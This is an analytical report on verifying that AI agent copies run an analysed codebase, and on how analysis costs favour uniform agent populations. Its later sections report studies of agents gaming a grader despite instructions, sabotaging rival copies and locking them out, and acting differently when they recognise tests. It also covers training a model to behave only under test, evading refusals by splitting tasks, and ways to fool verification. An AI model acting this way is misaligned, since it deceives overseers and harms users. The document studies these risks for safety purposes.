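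One way to check that an agent is a copy is to inspect its machine directly, by attaching instruments to the processor, copying its memory and working out what it runs. This might work for a small program on a single chip, but large models run on many chips at once, and the machine being inspected may be a decoy. The agent could instead keep detailed logs that the other side can audit at any time. An auditor could confirm from the logs that the right code ran, but not that nothing else ran beside it. If the other side knew the machine's total computing power, it could set hard puzzles to use up whatever the agreed program leaves free. The agent could still hide some capacity or solve the puzzles faster than expected, and it would be vulnerable while working on them.

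The two sides could also build a new agent together, where both can watch, and let it act for both. They would then have to agree on its goals, and either side could still build another agent in secret. A neutral host could run the agent and vouch for its code, but then everyone has to trust the host.

It may be simpler to make deception unprofitable than to check the code. In the trust game, the maker earns 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating, so defecting would leave it worse off if it then lost a deposit of more than 125. But somebody would have to establish that the agent really defected, and in the example the agent fakes a malfunction.

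### Attestation by hardware

Attestation gives the role of the neutral host to the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current machines:

1. The processor encrypts the agent's memory, so that the machine's operator can neither read nor change it.
2. When the software starts, the hardware measures what it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
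3. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's computing, supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The other party checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the analysed codebase before it sends any data.

This adds little overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. In the tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation layer added no overhead beyond that of the protected machine, which came from moving data in and out of protected memory. In April 2025, Yuan and colleagues had cited a much larger slowdown for processors, of up to a factor of two.

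Their stronger objection is that even if an approved model sits in protected memory, the server around it may answer requests with a different one. To prevent this, the measurement has to cover the whole serving program, and that program has to sign or encrypt its replies with a key that never leaves the protected machine. The measurement describes only what was present at launch, so the approved program must also not accept new instructions later.

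Song objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor, whose signing keys, firmware and resistance to physical attack must all be sound. It also ties users to certain chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A percentage describes this risk poorly, because the check is reliable until somebody breaks the chip's protection or steals a signing key. After that, a false copy can present evidence indistinguishable from a real copy's.

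### Re-running part of the work

If somebody else can produce an agent's output again, the output itself becomes evidence of the code behind it. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, build a check on this idea for groups of AI agents. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt, the tokens before it and some random numbers, which a starting value called the seed determines. With the same seed and settings, the model writes the same text again, so a checker can start anywhere:

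1. The agent under test hands over its prompt, its full output, the seed and the settings.
2. The checker picks a segment at random, for example tokens 401 to 450.
3. The checker gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the first 400 tokens, and lets it write the next 50.
4. If the new tokens differ from the original ones, the checker rejects the output.

Chong and colleagues timed this with the model Llama 3 on one GPU. The last column is simple arithmetic on their figures.

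| Work done | Time | Saving | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 792 tokens | 32.13 s | n/a | 0.041 s |
| Re-run the last 50 | 2.59 s | 12.4 times | 0.052 s |
| Re-run the last 100 | 5.25 s | 6.1 times | 0.053 s |
| Re-run the last 200 | 10.01 s | 3.2 times | 0.050 s |
| Re-run the last 400 | 19.85 s | 1.6 times | 0.050 s |

Re-running a token took a little longer than writing it in the first place. The checker saves time only by looking at a small part of the output, and it may therefore miss a change elsewhere. Suppose an output has k segments, the agent has tampered with f of them, and q checkers each re-run r segments chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them finds a tampered segment is

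1 − [(k − f choose r) / (k choose r)]^q.

If 2 of 20 segments have been tampered with, five checkers who re-run one segment each find the tampering about 41% of the time. Ten checkers find it 65% of the time, or over 88% if each re-runs two segments. But at two segments each, the ten checkers re-run 20 segments in total. A single checker could re-run the entire output with the same amount of work and be certain to find the tampering. Spreading the work helps when each checker has little time or no single checker is trusted. It matters less against an agent that has replaced its whole output with a cheaper model's, since re-running one segment will usually reveal that.

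The agent must not choose its own seed. If it could, it might try thousands of seeds until one made the approved model produce a chosen output, which would then pass every check.

Chong and colleagues conclude that the method requires everyone involved to use identical hardware and software. When they generated text on one type of GPU (an RTX 4000 Ada) and checked it on another (an A40), honest output failed the check. GPUs round their results, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the last digits differ. This occasionally changes a token, which can change all the text after it.

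Machines with identical equipment can produce identical outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. Results differed slightly between H100 and older A100 chips, so the system keeps a separate pool of checkers for each type of chip. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input matched in only 16 of 20 cases. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what has to stay the same for an exact replay, including driver versions, the number of GPUs and the other requests the machine is handling. It warns that matching everything on the list does not guarantee an identical result.

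This requirement rewards uniformity. Suppose instances are split evenly among five combinations of hardware and software. Each instance can then check only the fifth that share its combination, and each combination needs its own pool of checkers. If 90% of instances share one combination, nearly all instances can check one another, but an owner who picks a rare combination will struggle to find a checker for its agent. The pressure extends beyond the codebase to hardware, because two true copies on different chips would also fail the check.

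A check that tolerates small differences reduces this pressure. Karvonen and colleagues run the finished text through their own copy of the model in a single pass, which processes about three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one. At each position, they compare the provider's token with the one their copy would have chosen with the same seed, and measure how close the provider's token came to being chosen. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the correct one almost perfectly.

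Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test caught a small change in the randomness setting when the hardware matched, but missed it when the test was loosened to accept results from both A100 and H200 GPUs. Uniform hardware therefore still has an advantage, though a smaller one.

Re-running also requires the checker to have the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have these. For such a model, only the maker or an auditor with special access can re-run anything.

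### Cryptographic proof of inference

A cryptographic proof lets anyone check a computation without repeating it. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that works like a hash. With each reply, it sends a proof that the reply follows from the prompt, the committed weights and a seed that the provider didn't choose. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU, and the chance of accepting a false proof is about 1 in 2^103 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

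In Solberg's tests, one GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token run of the open-weights model Qwen2.5-32B. Proving the run took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof is about 140 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. As recently as April 2025, Yuan and colleagues considered such proofs unusable in practice, citing 13 minutes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Even the office-supplies buyer in the trust game could afford 6.4 cents, since the buyer gains $25 per honest deal.

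Yuan and colleagues also claim that a provider could fake the proof if the model is open source. This seems wrong for proofs like Solberg's, each of which ties one reply to one prompt. A provider can produce such a proof only if the committed model gives that reply to that prompt.

Solberg replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers so that every step has exactly one correct result. The new version's most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. However, whole-number versions of two related models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In this report's terms, the whole-number version is a different codebase, so a verdict on the original doesn't automatically cover it. The analysts would have to study the version that the provider can prove it is running.

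Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a closed model. He describes an Anthropic system, FlashProve, that hides the weights, but its default proof checks only one token of the reply.

A proof of inference covers the model but not necessarily the program around it. In the trust game, the model's reply might be to leave the money alone while the surrounding program transfers it anyway, and the proof of that reply would still be valid.

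Proving only a random sample of the computation takes less work than proving all of it. Song's system works with a model's normal arithmetic and hides the weights, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the common ways of saving money affect nearly the whole reply, and he says the system is not meant to protect against small changes to the output. That is reasonable for someone worried about being sold a cheaper model, but a user worried about theft needs more protection, because changing a single sentence can be enough to steal from them.

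*Seal, Then Sample* divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proves five. That works out to about a 97% chance of catching a provider who cheated on half of the pieces, but only a 3% chance if it cheated on one. In the one recorded run, preparing the model and committing to its weights took about 5.4 hours, a one-time step for each model. The inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours, mostly to compute the model in whole-number form, and checking took 46 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and opens only the values along a path of neurons. Checking then takes about 12 milliseconds for the much smaller Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.4 seconds for an earlier full proof.

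### Near-copies and similarity scores

A hash match fails after any change, however harmless. If a maker corrects a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions, the new version fails the test just as a completely different agent would. Hashing each layer separately helps a little, because a user can then see that the instructions changed but the weights didn't, though someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

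Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study agents that observe only a number, perhaps supplied by a mediator, that measures how different they are from each other. Each player submits a program with a threshold, and the program cooperates if the observed difference is at or below it. In their simplest example, the difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, so defecting always gives a player 1 more point and the other player 3 fewer.

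If both players set their threshold at 1, the gap is zero, the noise never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so this player defects when the noise is above 0.8, or 20% of the time. The other player, still at 1, defects when the noise is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. The first player gains 1 point each time it defects, or 0.2 on average, but loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from the other's defections, so its average falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither player gains by moving away from 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Programs that differ only slightly still cooperate most of the time.

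Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only a single number for how different they are can reach every cooperative outcome they could reach by reading each other's full code. They also tested whether neural networks can learn to use this number in a more complex version of the dilemma. Ordinary training led to mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do its best against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. On average, the players ended up slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

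The approach does not guarantee cooperation. Both players defecting remains an equilibrium, and thresholds below 1 can also be stable, in which case noise sometimes makes even identical programs defect on each other. The researchers also warn that their training method may produce agents that cooperate with opponents who are too different, which leaves those agents open to exploitation.

The check also depends on who measures the difference and how. A fingerprint like Bruckner's could supply a rough score, but when he used it to guess a model's family, the guess was right only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. In the neural-network experiment, the score was the average difference between the two agents' choices over random inputs, plus noise. An agent that behaved like an approved one on 99.9% of inputs and did the opposite on the rest would look almost identical by that measure.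 Its maker could wait for one of the rare inputs, or create one, when the most money was at stake.

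## Deciding how far one verdict carries from copy to copy

An auditor who has matched the hashes and checked the hardware's signature knows that an instance runs the analysed codebase. But the instance has its own inputs. It may serve a different customer, handle a larger sum, or act for the other party to a deal. Whether the verdict still holds depends on how the analysts reached it and on how the two instances differ.

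### Proofs cover every input, tests cover a sample

Consider a small trading program that can act for either side of a sale:

1. It reads from its input whether it is the buyer or the seller.
2. As the buyer, it pays the agreed price.
3. As the seller, it takes the payment and delivers nothing.

A program can cooperate as a buyer and defect as a seller, and every exact copy of it will do the same. An analyst who runs it a thousand times as the buyer will see a thousand honest payments. The verdict "this codebase cooperates" would then mislead everyone who buys from a copy.

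Attempting a proof would have caught this. The analyst would have to show that the program delivers whenever it has received payment, whatever the input, and the attempt fails at step 3. If the program did deliver, the proof would hold for every copy in either role, and nobody would have to repeat the work. But it would cover only the claim as stated, so the goods could still be worthless, and the proof might assume that the payment service reports payments correctly.

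Proofs also have a general limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent an attacker might have tampered with, whether the agent is still safe. The problem becomes manageable if the analyst considers only a limited number of steps. Nobody has a proof of this kind for the behaviour of a large neural network, so verdicts about how a model behaves rest on tests.

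A program that defects on 0.3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 randomly chosen tests without defecting (0.997^1000). After 1,000 clean tests, an analyst can therefore be about 95% confident that the program defects on less than 0.3% of inputs. In the trust game, a user who loses $100,000 in 0.3% of deals loses $300 per deal on average, which is little compared with the $25,000 gain from an honest deal.

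This confidence applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Testing an agent a thousand times as a buyer doesn't show how it behaves as a seller. The estimate also fails if somebody can choose the inputs, because a maker who knows that a certain phrase makes the agent steal can send that phrase to every copy on the same day.

### What can differ between instances of one model

Instances of one model can differ in their standing instructions, tools, memory, further training, owner, role, and whether they believe they are being tested. New instructions, tools or training produce a new codebase, though the old verdict may well still be right. Exact copies can still differ in memory, owner and role, so a verdict on one copy can be wrong for another even when every hash matches.

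Changes to instructions can have almost no effect or a very large one. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game under three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third made one agent the CEO. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing standing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking stopped even capable models from recognising scenarios as tests. An operator can hardly tell from the wording of a change how large its effect will be, so a verdict on a model's conduct needs some new tests when the instructions change.

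Agents given different tools may reach the same result by different means. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, with each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private message channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any message channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A finding of collusion based only on the version with messages would therefore have held for the other version too.

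There is less evidence on tools that let an agent do more, or on memory that builds up over weeks. *Agents of Chaos* describes a live laboratory where researchers looked for weaknesses in agents with persistent memory, email accounts and file access, but the study is exploratory.

Further training can reverse a verdict. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic trained its model Claude for business tasks and to withstand hostile agents. Claude then began to lie, threaten competitors, form cartels and withhold refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Customers would want an agent that resists exploitation, so a maker could easily ship an update like this as an improvement.

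An agent's owner matters because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the developer, the operator and the user may have conflicting claims on it. Its role can also matter. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), which covers tests of seven leading models by researchers in California, reports that models supervising other agents may misjudge their work if a poor review could get those agents shut down. A verdict that a model assesses work fairly might therefore hold when it marks essays but fail when it manages other agents.

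### When the agent recognises a test

The trust game assumed that an agent can't detect a test, or at least can't react to it, but current models can often detect one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

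Whether models act on this ability is much less clear. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* examines eight open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) on four sets of 500 questions, about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers took a piece of reasoning that did not mention a test.
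2. A third of the way through, they inserted a sentence about possibly being tested, and let the model continue from there.
3. For comparison, they inserted an unrelated sentence at the same point.

The share of any type of answer shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points when models brought up the possibility of a test unprompted. Inserting such a remark at the very start moved political answers 11.3 points towards taking no position. The researchers suspect that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

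Some models differed greatly from the average. The inserted sentence moved GPT-OSS-120b's political answers 26.1 points to the left, and Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety questions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its safety.

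Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it mention tests less sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

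The small effects come mostly from open-weight models that rarely misbehave anyway, so a test has little room to improve their behavior. The experiments also can't detect awareness of being tested that never appears in the written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found traces of such awareness in all six open-weight models it examined. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones from the models' internal activity.

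These models' makers also did not set out to deceive anybody, unlike the maker in the trust game. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type annotations to its Python code under test but not in deployment. The annotations are harmless, but a maker could try to use similar training to make an agent steal in deployment but not under test.

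In the trust game, the trusting equilibrium disappeared once the analysis failed to detect a defecting agent more than one time in six. If a defecting agent cooperates whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes a real deal for one, it needs to recognise only slightly more than one test in six to exceed that rate. Running more tests helps if the agent recognises each one independently, but an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same design.

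In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that a model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to how much its behaviour changed. A low detection score is therefore not enough reason to trust a test result. They recommend treating good behaviour under test as an optimistic upper bound for behaviour in use.

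### Copies with conflicting orders

In an experiment based on behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use, the copies differed only in the programming language each had to translate a program into. The company started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to convert a Python program on a fourth machine into its assigned language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

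All the models quickly took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One instance of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

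With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or never settled within the four hours. In some runs, all but one agent gave up. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But the more capable models also locked out their rivals faster, and some Mythos runs reached a truce only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its win.

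The instances were true copies in this report's terms, because they differed only in the target language, which was part of the task. Someone who tested one instance alone would have seen it convert a program and had little reason to expect sabotage.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce by holding a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. A verdict that the model settles conflicts peacefully would be correct here, but two of the three owners would not get their program in the language they wanted.

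### One exploit among a hundred copies

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, summarises a Google DeepMind paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro all had the same task. They worked on 71 mathematics problems that ranged from simple exercises to open questions. Their standing instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to get around verification would earn no credit. An automatic grader checked the proofs. The agents could post on a message board, message one another privately and read a shared library, which displayed every solution the grader accepted.

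After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found that it could get a false proof past the grader by redefining the notation. The accepted solution appeared in the library, where others could copy the method, and agents later shared it in messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the trick to get solutions to the remaining 34 problems accepted.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
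|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or reported the flaw |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the flaw |

Fourteen percent of the agents cheated. Some switched to cheating after they saw false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Others switched after repeatedly losing problems to cheats while they were still working on an honest proof. The whistleblowers could not stop the cheating because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and they could not remove false proofs.

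The 14% share of cheats depended on how many agents learned of the flaw, so it is not a fixed property of the codebase. Only 38 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of them (37%) used it. If the cheats had taken longer to finish off the problems, more agents would have learned of the flaw, and the share of cheats might have been higher. Agents with the same weights and instructions made opposite choices depending on chance and on what they had already seen. They took their peers' cheating as a reason to cheat, much as, according to Anderson, OpenAI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident cited their peers' attacks as a reason to carry on.

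Testing copies one at a time would probably have missed this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding the flaw within an hour, in line with one discovery among 100 agents. An analyst who tests ten copies separately for an hour each has about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one agent finds it within an hour is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and all the others can then copy the discovery.

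### Why verdicts on single copies don't add up

Groups can also fail without cheating. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong choice, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17–36% of the time.

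An attacker can exploit the same gap. Anderson describes a hacking group that had Claude divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. Each agent might pass a test of whether it refuses to help with an attack, even though together they carried one out.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that even a willingness to accept human correction may not carry over from one agent to a group. An agent is corrigible if it would rather wait for a human's decision than act on its own or switch itself off. In the paper's example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and one manager who can stop either. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign.

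Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48, though it is quite unsure of both figures. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, and the total profit is the average of the two profits with those weights. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes, and would approve a campaign worth 0.48 only about 62% of the time.

If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Both agents are corrigible when an analyst examines them one at a time. When both campaigns are still possible, the expected payoffs change (agent 1's estimate comes first):

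| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 now does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or waits. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. The only stable outcome is for both to launch without asking, because if one agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

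The two agents could be copies, since a single codebase might be optimistic about whichever campaign it manages. Both also expect less than they would if both had waited, which suggests a possible solution that the paper doesn't consider. Both could run an exact-match program, which here would wait only when it meets a copy of itself. Switching to another program would then lower agent 1's expected payoff from 0.39 to at most −0.10, and agent 2's from 0.40 to at most 0.10.

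Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to any number of agents when the profits of separate actions simply add up, because what the others contribute then doesn't affect an agent's choice. A small departure from additive profits is enough to break this. In their set-up, an agent waits as long as it expects no more than 0.5 from launching. An agent that expects 0.4 is corrigible on its own, but if running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15, launching is worth 0.55 to it when the other agent launches, and it stops waiting. The model is simple, with two agents that decide at the same moment, can't communicate and don't learn from each other, so real groups might do better or worse.

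### Re-analysing only what the claim depends on

A user who wants to rely on an existing verdict could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim precisely, including the roles, the sums of money and the number of interacting copies it covers.
2. List what differs between the analysed instance and the one at hand.
3. For each difference, decide whether the claim could depend on it.
4. Re-analyse only those parts and keep the rest of the verdict.

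A narrow claim leaves much less to re-analyse for each copy than a broad one. A narrow claim about the money-managing agent in the trust game is that no payment leaves the account without the user's approval, and the analysts have proved that the program around the model enforces this. A broad claim is that the agent keeps its agreements, and the evidence for it is a set of tests.

| What may differ | No payment without approval (proof) | Keeps its agreements (tests) |
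|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Carries over | Test again |
| Tools | Check any tool that can move money | Test again |
| Memory | Carries over | Test with realistic memories |
| Further training | Carries over | Test again |
| Owner or role | Carries over if the proof covers every role | Test each role |
| Agent may recognise tests | No effect | Compare tests with real use |
| Other copies present | Carries over for each account | Test copies together |

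One way to compare tests with real use is to count how often a model mentions being tested in each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in real traffic. The exception was an evaluation in which testers try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. A large gap would suggest that the tests look artificial, but the report adds that a model that never mentions tests may still recognise them.

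Re-testing can use up much of what sharing a verdict saves. Suppose five firms each run 2,000 copies of an agent under their own standing instructions, and the original analysis, which covers the first firm's instructions, costs $700,000. Suppose also that testing each new set of instructions costs 17% of that, the share that the seL4 team needed after a small change. Testing the other four firms' instructions brings the total to $700,000 + 4 × $119,000 = $1,176,000, or about $118 per copy instead of $70. If all 10,000 copies had different instructions, each new set would cost $119,000 to test for a single copy, about six times what the analysis is worth in the trust game. An owner with unusual instructions would have to run at least six copies to justify the tests, or use instructions that somebody else has already tested.

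## Estimating how strongly analysis costs favour uniform populations

An owner whose agent has unusual instructions can avoid the cost of new tests by switching to instructions that someone else has already tested. Each switch makes the population of agents slightly more uniform. The strength of this pressure depends mainly on how many dealings can rely on the same test result, and it can be estimated using the trust game.

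### The smallest share worth analysing

In the trust game, a $700,000 analysis pays for itself once it covers 35 dealings. The population model below also extends Kovařík and colleagues' example with simple arithmetic. Amounts without a dollar sign are in thousands of dollars.

Suppose a user has M dealings before the verdicts expire, each with an agent drawn at random from the population. If a codebase has a share x of the population, the user will meet it about Mx times, so analysing it costs 700/(Mx) per dealing. The user won't pay more than 20 per dealing, so the codebase needs a share of at least 35/M. Below that, the user refuses to deal with any copy, and the maker earns nothing.

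| Dealings per user (M) | Smallest share worth analysing | Most codebases that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.35% | 285 |

A new maker cannot enter a market where each user has 100 dealings, however good its agent is, because nobody would check its code until it had 35% of the population. Where each user has 10,000 dealings, the market can support hundreds of codebases, but only if their shares are nearly equal.

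Lower stakes have the same effect as fewer dealings. In the office-supplies example, an analysis has to cover 35,000 purchases to be worthwhile, so a buyer who makes 100,000 of them can also justify analysing only two codebases.

Users can escape much of this pressure by sharing verdicts. If 100 users with 100 dealings each buy their analyses together, the minimum share falls from 35% to 0.35%. An insurer that covers many users, or an auditor that publishes its verdicts, would therefore allow more codebases, if someone settles who pays.

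The pressure is also stronger on some layers of a codebase than on others. If testing a changed layer costs 17% of a full analysis, or 119, a variant of an analysed codebase needs six dealings instead of 35. A user with 100 dealings could then rely on one codebase and ten variants of it, but on only two unrelated codebases. Analysis costs thus favour groups of near-copies built on a common base. Since the model is probably the hardest layer to re-analyse, the variants are likely to share the model and differ in their instructions and tools.

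### How a small lead grows

Above the minimum share, the maker earns 25 per dealing whatever the size of its codebase. The user, however, gains more from dealing with a common codebase:

gain per dealing = 25 − 1.25 × 700/(Mx) = 25 − 875/(Mx)

Suppose two codebases have shares of 60% and 40%. At M = 100, the user gains 10.4 per dealing with the larger one and 3.1 with the smaller, a difference of 7.3. At M = 10,000, the gains are 24.85 and 24.78, a difference of only 0.07.

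This difference matters only if users can act on it, for example by choosing whom they deal with. The larger codebase will then attract more users, its share will rise, and its lead will widen. The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of growth:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here f is the gain from dealing with a particular codebase, and f̄ is the average gain over the whole population. A codebase grows when it brings more than the average, and it grows faster the larger it already is. With two codebases, the average gain is 25 − 1,750/M at any split, and the equation becomes

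dx/dt = (1,750/M) × (x − ½).

An even split is an unstable equilibrium, because any share above 50% keeps growing, at a speed that depends on M. If the split starts at 51 to 49, the smaller codebase falls below the minimum share about 140 times sooner at M = 100 than at M = 10,000.

At large M, almost any other difference between the codebases can stop this process. The table gives the extra value per dealing that a smaller codebase must offer users to match a single larger rival. It might offer that value by specializing in their kind of business.

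| Shares | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 7.3 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 90% and 10% | nobody analyses the smaller one | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| 99% and 1% | nobody analyses the smaller one | nobody analyses the smaller one | 8.7 |

With 10,000 dealings, a codebase with a 40% share can compete if it is worth about $70 more per dealing, on a profit of $25,000. A newcomer with a 1% share still needs to be worth $8,700 more. Analysis costs therefore protect established codebases against newcomers much more than they favour the largest codebase over the second largest.

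### Copies in a competitive market

The argument that trusted copies will take over predates today's AI agents. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, software models that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. An owner could save an emulation's state, put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software to determine its loyalties. Every new copy of the saved state would start with the same motives.

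Copies may change as they gather experience, which is another form of the memory problem. Shulman proposes letting each copy work for a short time and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the saved state. The emulations would have to accept deletion, and he calls a group of copies willing to make such sacrifices for shared aims a superorganism.

In an open market, he then argues, owners make more copies for as long as a copy earns more than the rent of the computer it runs on, so wages fall until they barely cover that rent. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one line of emulations outbid the rest for computers. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could end up "overwhelmingly dominating an unregulated market". Regulation might prevent this in one country, but he expects countries without such rules to grow faster and put pressure on the others.

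Most of the advantages Shulman lists have little to do with checking. An owner could save a worker's state at peak concentration and start every short task from it, which might multiply output severalfold. The owner could also try out training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep the best result. Shulman lists tested loyalty as another benefit but doesn't estimate how much it would contribute on its own.

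The tipping model adds a reason for caution. If competition removes all profit, an advantage of 0.07 per dealing might eventually decide the outcome, but an equally small advantage for a specialist might do the same.

The economist Robin Hanson's main objection to a single version is specialization. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge back into one mind that keeps everything they learned. The version that does best on average may then be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

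The model gives rough estimates of this. Suppose a user's dealings fall evenly into 20 kinds of work, and the user can deal either with one generalist codebase or with a different specialist for each kind. With 10,000 dealings, each specialist has 500 and must be worth about 1.7 more per dealing than the generalist, or 7% of the normal profit. With 1,000 dealings, each must be worth 16.6 more. With 100, each has five dealings, so nobody analyses any of the specialists.

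Hanson does expect some uniformity, because he thinks training will have a natural efficient scale at which all workers who do a certain range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation. He sees no reason for this to spread to the whole economy, because shared values become harder to maintain as species, firms and nations grow. He also argues that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared loyalty, at little extra cost.

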